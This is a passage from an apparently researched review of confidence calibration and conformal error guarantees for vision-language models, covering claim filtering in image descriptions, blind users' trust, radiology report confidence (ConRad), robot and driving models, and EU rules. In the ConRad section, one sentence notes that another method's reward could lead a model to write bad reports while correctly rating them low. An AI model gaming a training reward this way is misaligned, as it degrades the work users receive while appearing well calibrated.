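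The better confidence score, the probability of "Yes", probably explains most of the difference. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues replaced it with token probability in their own procedure, the system withheld 74% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions. With a score based on the stability of the model's internal representations, it withheld 64%. The system withheld more descriptions with these weaker scores, but the error stayed within the guaranteed level both times.

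IntroConformal does not always withhold less, though. For LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of birds, cars and dogs, it withheld 78%, compared with ConfLVLM's 61%.

### What the bound counts

Counting a withheld description as zero error makes sense if silence is harmless, but it can hide a high error rate among the descriptions users receive. That rate is

average error ÷ share of descriptions given.

For IntroConformal on LLaVA-1.5, this is 0.054 ÷ 0.75 = 0.072. A system that withholds 90% of its descriptions could make only false claims in the other 10% and still have an average error of 0.10.

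The number of withheld descriptions also understates the loss of information, because the filter usually removes claims from the descriptions it lets through. The results on MSCOCO for five models were:

| Model | Average error | Withheld entirely | Error in descriptions given | False claims removed | Share of removed claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.054 | 25% | 0.072 | 97% | 59% |
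| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.065 | 23% | 0.084 | 95% | 71% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 0.037 | 13% | 0.043 | 94% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.045 | 0% | 0.045 | 85% | 81% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.036 | 0% | 0.036 | 79% | 88% |

The last column is 1 minus what the study calls precision, the share of removed claims that were false. Precision was 0.414 for LLaVA-1.5. In a baseline from Li and colleagues' study, removing 10% of claims at random caught 10.4% of the errors, which supports reading the scores as a measure of how well the filter finds false claims.

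For every model, most of the claims the filter removed were true. Out of 1,000 claims by LLaVA-1.5, of which about 333 are false, the filter would remove roughly 324 false claims and 460 true ones, leaving about 9 false claims and 210 true ones. Newer models make fewer false claims, so the filter removes even more true claims for each false one. It never removed a whole description by Qwen3-VL-8B, but it removed more than seven of that model's true claims for each false one.

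The bound also gives every remaining claim in a description the same weight. One of LLaVA-1.5's claims about another image was "The image is a black and white photograph", which is true but uninformative. A description with nine claims like this and one wrong dose has an error of only 0.10. Adding more such claims would lower the error further without making the caption safer. A team can prevent this by applying the procedure only to the claims that matter, such as names, amounts and doses.

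Because the error rate is averaged over descriptions, a false claim counts as 1.0 if it is the only claim left in its description but as 0.05 if 20 claims are left. The guarantee of 0.170 therefore doesn't mean that at least 83% of all the claims users receive are true, although Atabuzzaman and colleagues describe it in similar terms.

### Intervals for caption quality

Conformal methods can also put a range around a score for the whole caption. The range predicts how people would rate the caption, not whether each claim is true. Results for these ranges still show how conformal guarantees behave on data from different sources.

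Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026), in *BEiTScore++*, trained a network to predict a caption's human rating on a scale from 0 to 1, along with an interval around that prediction. They then used a calibration set to adjust the interval widths so that 90% of the intervals would contain the human rating. The calibration captions came from four datasets, three of which also supplied test captions. Two other test sets were not used for training or calibration.

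The table gives the share of intervals that contained the human rating. For the "pooled" column, the researchers fitted one adjustment to all the calibration data. For "most cautious", they sorted the calibration images into 63 groups by similarity, fitted an adjustment to each group, and used the adjustment that gave the widest intervals.

| Test set | In the calibration data? | Pooled | Most cautious | Average width, most cautious |
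|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | yes | 97.0% | 97.6% | 0.21 |
| VICR | yes | 86.9% | 90.5% | 0.34 |
| Nebula | yes | 78.9% | 85.6% | 0.38 |
| Flickr8K-Expert | no | 79.0% | 82.8% | 0.26 |
| Composite | no | 59.2% | 69.9% | 0.45 |

On familiar data, the guarantee held on average but failed for part of the data. Polaris supplied about half of the calibration captions. With a single adjustment for all the data, its intervals contained the rating more often than the target required, while Nebula's fell 11 percentage points short of the target.

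The fall to 59.2% on Composite shows how far coverage can drop outside the calibration data. Gomes and colleagues found that the most cautious adjustment helped mainly by widening all the intervals. On Composite, the widened intervals spanned almost half of the rating scale and still missed 30% of the ratings.

The intervals did not reliably widen on harder images. The median width of the larger version's intervals rose from about 0.40 to 0.45 with moderate blur, but the intervals narrowed again with the strongest blur. The researchers suggest that the network becomes confident that the caption doesn't match such an image. They measured only width in this test, so it is unknown how often those intervals contained the human rating.

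### Flagging single words

The same researchers had earlier used conformal risk control to flag wrong words in captions, in *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2025). Their method starts from CLIPScore, which rates a caption by the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the caption and the image. It hides random words and parts of the image and recomputes the score many times. A word is suspicious if hiding it tends to raise the score.

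The threshold for flagging a word was chosen so that at most 20% of the flags would be false alarms. On FOIL-it, a set of captions in which one noun may have been swapped for a similar one, such as "cat" for "dog", the measured rate was 20.2%. On FOIL-nocaps, which includes less familiar objects, the same threshold gave 18.6%, so in this case the bound held despite the change of data.

The method did less well on captions with several kinds of error. For these, the researchers tried to limit the share of correct words that the program flagged to 30% and 35%. The measured rates were 31.4% and 36.8%. Chance may explain part of these small overshoots, but Gomes and colleagues also point to differences between the calibration and test captions. A threshold calibrated on long captions is too strict for short ones, and too lenient in the reverse case.

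These bounds limit false alarms but not missed errors. At the 20% setting on FOIL-it, the program identified the incorrect word in only 40% of the captions that had one. A blind user would benefit more from a limit on missed errors, even if it led to extra warnings.

The study also adjusts intervals around CLIPScore itself. Because CLIPScore isn't on the same scale as human ratings, the researchers tuned these intervals to be wider where the score was further from the human rating, not to contain that rating a given share of the time. They therefore shouldn't be read as 90% intervals.

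### How the guarantee fails

New kinds of image are the most obvious problem. IntroConformal's behaviour on them would depend on how the VLM answers when it can't make out what an image shows. IntroConformal would remove nearly every claim from a model that defaults to "No", as three models did in the thickest fog Fauzan and Surya tested, but it would keep the guesses of a model that defaults to "Yes". None of the tests of IntroConformal or ConfLVLM used degraded images or photographs taken by blind people.

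A change in the mixture of images is enough to break the bound, even if the calibration set included every kind. Suppose the average error is 0.03 on clear photographs and 0.18 on dark ones:

| | Dark photographs | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration set | 10% | 0.045 |
| In use during winter | 40% | 0.090 |

The error has doubled, even though the model and threshold are the same. For gradual changes, Li and colleagues suggest updating the calibration set regularly or giving older examples less weight. For large changes, they suggest a separate detector that recognises unfamiliar images. A detector can keep the error rate down in practice, but it doesn't restore the guarantee.

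Biased labels are harder to notice because every figure the team computes will look fine. If the labeller overlooks half of the false claims, a measured error of 0.046 means a true error of 0.092, and the guarantee of 0.170 allows a true error of up to 0.34. Adding calibration images reduces the margin for chance but doesn't correct the bias.

Like the corrections described earlier, the threshold needs refitting after any change to the model or the prompts, including the prompt that splits descriptions into claims. Atabuzzaman and colleagues point out that this also applies to models behind commercial services. A team using such a service should ask for a fixed version and keep a set of labelled images to check that the scores haven't changed.

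Calibration on ordinary images also does not protect against tampering. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* that deliberate changes to an image can reverse the ranking of confidence scores without changing the answers.

A subgroup can have a much higher error rate than the average even when every assumption holds. Suppose 20 of 1,000 descriptions are of medicines, and half of the claims left in them are false. These 20 descriptions add only 0.01 to the average error. If the error on everything else is 0.035, the total is 0.044, which is low enough to pass IntroConformal's test for a target of 0.10.

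Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave guarantees for separate groups to future work. Gomes and colleagues note that a guarantee for every individual input is very hard, if not impossible, so the usual compromise is to calibrate separately for a few groups chosen in advance. Each group then needs its own labelled images, and the system must recognise which group a new photograph belongs to.

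For a strict target, the choice of inequality greatly affects how many images a group needs. With Hoeffding's margin, guaranteeing an error of at most 1% for medicines takes more than 11,500 images, even with a single preset threshold and no errors, because the margin is the same size whether errors are common or rare. If each image gives one claim that is simply right or wrong, the exact calculation used earlier for 300 error-free captions needs only 230 error-free images at the same 10% failure probability. Gomes and colleagues use a tighter combination of inequalities that also works for errors between 0 and 1, and a team with few labelled medicines should do the same.

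## Use in assistive description, radiology and robotics

The value of a confidence score depends on whether its recipient can check the output. A radiologist can look at the X-ray again, but a blind user often has nothing to compare a caption with, and a robot may have only seconds before it acts.

| | Assistive description | Radiology reports | Robots and driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the confidence | the blind or low-vision user | a radiologist | a monitoring program or a person standing by |
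| What they can do with it | retake the photograph, try another app, ask a sighted person | re-examine the image and correct the report | stop, slow down or hand over control |
| Worst error | a believable wrong detail, such as a dose | a missed or invented finding that changes treatment | continuing towards a collision or other irreversible damage |
| What researchers have measured | how much users trust descriptions | calibration against reference reports, and a small comparison with clinicians | robot calibration in simulation, and VLM answers about altered road images |

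### How blind users check descriptions

Many users are already more careful when a mistake could do more harm. *Say It My Way* reports that participants wanted confirmation from a sighted person, or agreement among several AI tools, for medication labels and medical reports. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) double-checks anything about medicine. This precaution depends on the user knowing that the object is a medicine, so it fails when the caption misidentifies the medicine as seasoning.

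Users can also catch errors using what they already know. In *More Than Just Access* (2026), a participant noticed a wrong measurement because they knew the subject, not because the system had signalled any doubt. This check is weakest when users know least about what is in front of them, which is also when they most need a description.

*Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* found that participants often blamed their own camera angle or lighting for low-stakes errors. A bare "low confidence" message could encourage this. A user might retake a good photograph several times when the problem is that the model can't read the typeface. A message that gives the reason, if the system can determine it, would be more useful.

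Users' own certainty is also a poor indicator of whether a system's output is correct. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites earlier research on blind and low-vision people using an object recogniser. When they believed its output, they were almost as certain of the wrong answers as of the right ones.

### Putting doubt into words

The obvious remedy is to state the model's confidence in the caption. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, first tried this with six blind Twitter users, who went through 14 tweets with automatic captions, four of which were completely wrong. The researchers warned the participants that captions could be wrong and explained the phrases that expressed confidence.

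The participants noticed these phrases but seldom acted on them. One photograph showed Hillary Clinton walking onto a stage, but its caption began "I am not really confident" and described a man doing a skateboard trick. The accompanying tweet said that some people think "our best days are behind us". One participant reconciled the caption with the tweet by imagining an older skateboarder, and said she would probably have shared the tweet.

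A second, online experiment had 100 blind or visually impaired participants. Each read ten tweets with captions in one of four styles:

| | Chance of being right | Chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | "There's an 80% chance that's…" | "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but…" |
| Words | "I'm really confident that's…" | "There's a small chance I could be wrong, but…" |

When the caption didn't fit the tweet, emphasising the chance of error lowered trust slightly, to an average of 1.8 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.0 for the positive wording. Ratings of how much the caption helped people understand the image fell from 3.8 to 3.4 out of 5. Using numbers rather than words made no significant difference. MacLeod and colleagues recommend the negative wording because it encourages scepticism where it is needed.

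All four captions that didn't fit their tweets were at least partly wrong, so the extra distrust was justified. But two of the four captions that did fit were wrong too. One described two otters as a bear, and the other mentioned broccoli in a dish of pasta with pesto. The negative wording did not lower trust in the captions that fit, and people rated them slightly more helpful (4.0 against 3.8). Participants seem to have judged a caption mainly by whether it made sense with the tweet, which doesn't help them catch a believable error.

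The reported confidence had very little effect on trust, which averaged 2.0 for captions with high confidence and 1.96 for those with low confidence. This may have been fortunate, because the system was 98% confident that an alligator on a golf course was a horse. Rewording can't correct a wrong score, so "There's a 2% chance I'm wrong" was as misleading as the positive version.

The phrases also misrepresented the confidence scores. The positive scale used "I'm pretty sure" for any confidence from 26% to 60%, so a caption that was more likely wrong than right could sound reliable. For scores of 25% or less, the positive phrase was "I'm only sort of confident" and the negative one was "I have absolutely no idea but my best guess is". The negative phrase expresses much more doubt, so part of the effect of negative wording may come from stronger language. A team that uses such phrases should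 test what probability listeners take each one to mean.

### Showing several descriptions

Modern descriptions are too long for one opening phrase to convey their reliability, since most of a paragraph may be right and one number wrong. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) instead presents a system that lets users hear where several descriptions disagree. The system ran GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet three times each on the same image and prompt. Another model split the nine descriptions into claims and merged them into one text, with phrases such as "a marble or glass or wood top". It then summarized the models' agreements, their disagreements and the details that only one model mentioned.

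Fifteen blind and low-vision people tested the system on nine images, six from VizWiz and three from Reddit. Each participant received a single description for three images, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the merged text and summary for the rest. They had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable, meaning wrong, impossible to verify from the image, or a matter of opinion. They then rated the description's reliability from 1 to 7.

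| | One description | List of nine | Merged text and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average perceived reliability | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |
| Parts flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Wrong or unverifiable claims flagged | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Share of these factual flags that were justified | 78% | 80% | 88% |

Trust clearly fell, and the last row is the best evidence that the lower trust was also better placed. The share of justified flags stayed about the same with the list and rose somewhat with the merged text. It should have dropped if hearing several versions had just made people suspicious of everything. That row excludes flags about opinions, as well as a few irrelevant comments.

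The increase in justified flags from 18 to 91 overstates the improvement. Nine descriptions usually contain more distinct errors than one, so participants had more to find. Chen and colleagues didn't count the errors that participants missed, so it is unknown whether participants found a larger share of the errors.

All nine images were also deliberately challenging. A lower rating is probably appropriate for such images, but the study can't show whether people would also lose trust in good descriptions of easy images. A stronger test would mix easy and hard images, have people rate their trust in individual claims, and compute the AUROC of those ratings.

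Once participants could see where the models disagreed, they relied almost entirely on those disagreements. Inconsistency was the reason for 112 of the 118 flags with the merged text. Participants could therefore miss errors that all three models share, which the summary lists under "agreements". One participant said she felt "pretty secure" about the points on which the models agreed.

The percentages that the system can attach to claims are also easy to misunderstand. One example description mentions a shelf with "books (33%) and a television (33%)". The books were in all three GPT-4o descriptions and no others, and the television was in all three Gemini descriptions and no others. Both objects may well be there, but a listener could easily take 33%, the share of descriptions that mention each object, as the probability that it exists.

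The 15 participants differed on how they wanted to hear the level of support. Five ranked the names of the models first, four preferred percentages, four preferred no indicator and two preferred words such as "moderately supported". Most liked the summary best, and 13 said the full list was too much to process with a screen reader. A system could give the short summary by default and offer the details on request.

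When participants saw only one description, they had weaker clues to its reliability. They mostly flagged a lack of detail, and sometimes phrases such as "appears to be". One participant thought a chart description was very reliable because it had no such phrases, although the descriptions of that chart were among those with the most factual errors. Readers can take confident wording as a sign of reliability even if the system's developers did not intend it as one.

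### ConRad: confidence for radiology reports

A radiologist can check a draft report against the image, so even an imperfect confidence score may help them decide where to look first. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give such scores with a method called ConRad. They started from MedGemma, a medical VLM with about 4 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits. The model takes a patient's chest X-rays and the reason for the examination, then writes the findings and a confidence score from 0 to 10, which the researchers divide by 10.

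One version of ConRad gives a single confidence score for the whole report, and the other gives a score after every sentence. Both are trained on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports.

For whole reports, the measure of correctness is GREEN. A language model compares the generated report with the radiologist's and gives a score *s* from 0 to 1, based on the matching findings and the clinically significant errors. With a stated confidence *c*, the reward is

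reward = 100 × [s log c + (1 − s) log(1 − c)].

This is a logarithmic proper scoring rule, and it is highest when the confidence *c* equals the GREEN score *s*. For a report with a GREEN score of 0.3, a confidence of 0.3 gives −61 and a confidence of 0.9 gives −164. As with log loss, the program has to keep *c* slightly away from 0 and 1.

Like VL-Calibration, ConRad uses reinforcement learning, but it applies the training signal only to the confidence numbers, not to the words of the report. The model is therefore not directly rewarded for writing a bad report and correctly giving it low confidence, a behavior that VL-Calibration's reward could encourage. ConRad used 3,000 examples for whole reports and 1,500 for sentences.

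The table compares ConRad with other sources of confidence. Correlation measures how well the confidence tracks the GREEN score, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one.

| Source of confidence | ECE | Correlation | Average GREEN score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.531 | 0.340 | 0.286 |
| Probability that the report is "true" | 0.399 | 0.166 | 0.287 |
| Agreement among sampled reports | 0.436 | 0.333 | 0.297 |
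| Network reading the internal state | 0.121 | 0.372 | 0.299 |
| Stated, before training | 0.642 | 0.136 | 0.257 |
| Stated, after ordinary supervised training | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.252 |
| Stated, after ConRad | 0.106 | 0.431 | 0.252 |

ConRad cut the ECE of stated confidence by more than 80% and made stated confidence track quality better. But comparing ECE is unfair to the first three methods, because nobody rescaled their scores. Most reports had low GREEN scores, so any method that learned to give low numbers would have a lower ECE. Correlation is a fairer comparison because it doesn't change when scores are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. ConRad's correlation is 0.431, compared with 0.340 for the average token probability.

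The separate network that reads the model's internal state had an ECE and correlation close to ConRad's, with overlapping 95% intervals, and the reports produced with it had a higher average GREEN score (0.299 against 0.252). Asking MedGemma to state its confidence had lowered report quality even before any training. A hospital with access to the model's weights might therefore prefer the separate network.

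Calibration also has an unusual meaning here. A confidence of 0.3 means that reports given that confidence should have an average GREEN score of 0.3, not that 30% of them are safe to use. A radiologist would need to know this before relying on the confidence value.

Without retraining, ConRad had an ECE of 0.034 on IU-Xray, another chest X-ray collection, compared with 0.310 for the untrained confidence. The low ECE is encouraging, but the paper doesn't report a correlation or AUROC for this test. Confidence may have been about right on average without being lower for the worse reports.

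### Review by a radiologist

Confidence for each sentence is potentially more useful because it can direct the radiologist to a particular finding, but it is also harder to estimate accurately. ConRad lowered sentence-level ECE from 0.438 to 0.239 and raised AUROC from 0.558 to 0.633. A sentence counted as correct if the reference report supported its finding.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues report how many sentences remain above several thresholds and how many of those are correct. Subtracting one threshold's figures from the next gives approximate results for each band of confidence:

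| Stated confidence | Sentences | Supported by the reference report |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53 | 64% |
| 8 or 9 | 2,053 | 56% |
| 6 or 7 | 2,528 | 40% |
| 5 or less | 1,683 | 28% |

The model's confidence levels are in the right order but still far too high. More than a third of the sentences it rated as certain had no support in the radiologist's report. Some may be true, since radiologists also leave things out, but the label doesn't distinguish them from the false ones.

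By these figures, if a hospital had radiologists check only sentences with a confidence below 8, they would still check two thirds of the sentences. The other third would go unreviewed, including about 930 unsupported sentences, a quarter of all the unsupported ones. The scores could do some good, and would be less dangerous, if radiologists read every sentence and used the scores to decide which to check most carefully.

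Automatically deleting low-confidence sentences can make a radiology report worse. Keeping only the sentences with a confidence of 10 lowered the reports' average GREEN score from 0.262 to 0.097, because it removed so many findings. Bani-Harouni and colleagues therefore recommend flagging doubtful sentences for review. But if the model overlooks a finding such as a collapsed lung, there is no sentence to flag, so a person still has to look at the image without relying on the draft.

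The researchers also asked three raters to judge every sentence in 50 reports on a five-point scale from "Reject" to "Accept". ConRad's confidence correlated at 0.268 with the average rating, compared with 0.069 for the untrained model. With only 50 reports, the 95% interval around 0.268 runs from about −0.01 to 0.51. On a stricter measure, which required most raters to accept every sentence, the correlation was 0.103 and the AUROC was 0.610. The abstract's claim that the scores are "well aligned with clinicians' judgment" is stronger than these results justify.

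The stricter measure also indicates how good the reports were. The untrained confidence had an ECE of 0.842 on it. If the model was overconfident throughout, fewer than one report in six can have passed, because confidence can't exceed 1. Using such reports without review would be unacceptable, whatever confidence scores came with them.

*CONRep* (2026) sorts the output of existing report-writing models into high and low confidence without retraining them. The high-confidence outputs agreed significantly more with radiologists' annotations than the low-confidence ones did. Sorting could help radiologists decide which drafts to review first, but this difference doesn't show that errors in the high-confidence group are rare enough for radiologists to skip reviewing it.

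None of these results shows that confidence scores improve a radiologist's work. Testing this would require radiologists to read the same cases with and without the scores, while researchers record missed findings and reading time. The main danger to test for is that radiologists check unflagged sentences less carefully.

### Robots that estimate their own success

A robot's confidence usually goes to a program that can stop the task or call a person. Zollo and Zemel ran the most detailed calibration study for robots. They tested four vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, in LIBERO, a simulated environment where a robot arm performs household tasks. Each task set had 500 trials, and the study covered 22 combinations of model and task set, including compressed versions of one model.

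The confidence is the average probability of the tokens that encode the robot's next movement. Zollo and Zemel mainly measured it before the robot moved, when stopping is still harmless. The table shows some of their results. The last column is the Brier score from giving every trial of a combination the same confidence, equal to that combination's success rate.

| Model and task set | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
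|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |
| NORA, Object | 96.0% | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |

OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be better calibrated on tasks where they succeeded more often. This pattern was less clear for NORA and UniVLA. NORA succeeded in 96% of the Object trials, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.04 of its ECE of 0.210. The rest must be underconfidence, which would make a monitor interrupt a robot that was doing well. OpenVLA had a more dangerous problem on LIBERO-10. It failed almost half the time, but if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 91%.

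In all 22 combinations, the Brier score was worse than that of the constant. The comparison slightly favours the constant, because it uses the test trials' own success rate. Even so, before any correction, the robot's past success rate would have been a better guide for an operator than its confidence at the start of a task.

In six combinations that Zollo and Zemel tracked over time, calibration improved sharply until the robot was about halfway through its task, then levelled off or got worse. Confidence differed most between successful and failed trials around the midpoint.

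The late decline occurs because the token probabilities measure confidence in the robot's next movement rather than its chance of completing the task. If the robot has knocked over a bottle, that chance may be zero, but it can still assign a high probability to its next movement. Averaging all the confidence scores since the start helped separate successes from failures, but generally raised ECE because the average stayed too high after a failure.

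Zollo and Zemel illustrate how a monitor might use this pattern. It would stop the robot if confidence was in the lowest 10% for that point in the task and the gripper was within a few inches of an object. In one trial with a wine bottle, this rule would have stopped the robot before it knocked the bottle over. In another, confidence started low but recovered before the robot got close, and the task succeeded. The rule would also have stopped one successful trial unnecessarily, because confidence dropped below the threshold during a grasp. The rule is a proof of concept, and a working version would have to estimate how far the task has progressed, which the study calculated only after each trial had ended.

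### Two corrections for robot confidence

The first correction is a prompt ensemble. A language model rewords the instruction in 20 ways, such as "lift the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl". The robot computes a confidence for each version and averages them to get the final score. It still carries out the movement it chose for the original instruction.

This lowered OpenVLA's ECE from 0.088 to 0.053 on Spatial tasks, from 0.060 to 0.036 on Object tasks and from 0.151 to 0.116 on Goal tasks, but made little difference to the other three models. The Brier scores improved less. OpenVLA's score on Object tasks fell only from 0.108 to 0.105, just below the constant's score.

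Rewording the instruction often changed the movement. Excluding the gripper, the first movement matched the original exactly in only 10% to 43% of cases, although most differences were small. The average confidence therefore includes movements that the robot won't make.

The second correction, action-wise Platt scaling, treats each part of a movement separately. OpenVLA's movements have seven parts, covering the arm's position and rotation and the gripper. Opening or closing the gripper is common in the training data, while some wrist rotations are rare, so the same token probability can mean different things. If p₁ to p₇ are the seven probabilities, the corrected confidence is

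c = (1 ÷ 7) × Σ σ(a_d × p_d + b_d),

where each part *d* has its own *a* and *b*. Ordinary Platt scaling would use one pair for all of them.

Zollo and Zemel fitted the correction on 20% of the trials and tested it on the other 80%, repeating this with 1,000 random splits. ECE differed by up to a factor of two between parts of the movement. Separate corrections consistently gave a lower ECE than a single one, by almost 20% in some cases. A captioning team could likewise fit separate corrections for colours, names and numbers if it has enough labelled claims of each kind.

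All of this evidence comes from simulation, with models fine-tuned for the tasks. Real robots have noisy sensors, delays and worn parts, and they encounter objects that weren't in the training data. Zollo and Zemel say that their results don't show that the models are safe in the real world. A comparable test on hardware would take thousands of runs.

### Driving in bad weather

Abstention is harder in driving. A captioning app can withhold a caption with little harm, but a car that stops responding at speed creates a new danger. Low confidence has to trigger a safe action, such as slowing down, early enough to be effective.

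In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) introduced DriveBench, a test with 20,498 questions and answers about road scenes and 17 settings, including clean images, several kinds of corruption and text with no image. VLMs often gave plausible answers without visual evidence, according to a summary in *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025).

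An uneven mix of correct answers can make a driving model look well calibrated even if it ignores the camera. In one set of multiple-choice questions about a vehicle's behaviour, "Going Straight" is correct about 78.6% of the time. A model that always gave that answer with 78.6% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on this set, and fog would not change its accuracy or its expected calibration error (ECE). It would also be wrong every time the vehicle turned, with no drop in confidence. A driving test therefore needs separate results for turning, braking and other rare events.

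*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tests more directly whether models use the image, by changing the weather in a scene and rewording the questions. Moondream 2B, a small VLM, gave largely the same answers whatever the weather. InternVL3-8B answered consistently when the question was paraphrased but failed when it was negated. Agreement across paraphrases, which prompt ensembles rely on, could therefore make a model look reliable when it has not understood the scene. Asking the negated question as well is a further check that takes little extra computation.

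These results cover only the models' answers. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also measured confidence, testing general and driving-specific VLMs on clean and corrupted images. No model did consistently well on accuracy, calibration and AUROC, and improvements in accuracy did not always make confidence more reliable. Developers can't assume that a model trained for driving, or one that is more accurate on rainy images, will also give lower confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

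An explicit option to decline can help, but its wording matters. In the fog experiment by Fauzan and Surya, which used everyday photographs instead of road scenes, Qwen3-VL-2B declined 85% of questions at a visibility of 7.8 metres when the option was worded to say that the image was too unclear, but only 53% when it was "I don't know". The wording made almost no difference for two of the other models. Teams should therefore test the exact wording they will use on the model they will release.

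### Legal requirements and missing evidence

The main EU rules, the Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) and the AI Act (2024/1689), neither require a system to output a confidence score nor set a maximum calibration error. Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation requires diagnostic devices to be sufficiently accurate, precise and stable for their intended purpose, and manufacturers must state the limits of accuracy. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and their instructions must declare the accuracy and the metrics used. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interpret its output and guard against relying on it too much. Calibrated scores could help a manufacturer meet these duties. Both sets of duties depend on a product's intended purpose, so a general captioning app may fall outside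 them.

None of the studies in this section tracked confidence and correctness together in everyday use. This is hard to measure because the confidence score, or the user's trust, affects which errors are found. Blind users can report only the errors they notice, so the most believable ones will go unreported. A service would need permission to have sighted people check a random sample of photographs and captions, including those no one complained about.

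In radiology, comparing a model's draft with the signed report can overstate the draft's accuracy, because a radiologist who sees a high confidence score may change less. Some cases therefore need a second reader who sees neither the draft nor its score. In robotics, stopping a low-confidence task prevents anyone from learning whether it would have failed. The operator can let a random share of these tasks continue and record the results if failure would be harmless, but has to leave the gap in the data or fill it from simulation if failure could injure someone.
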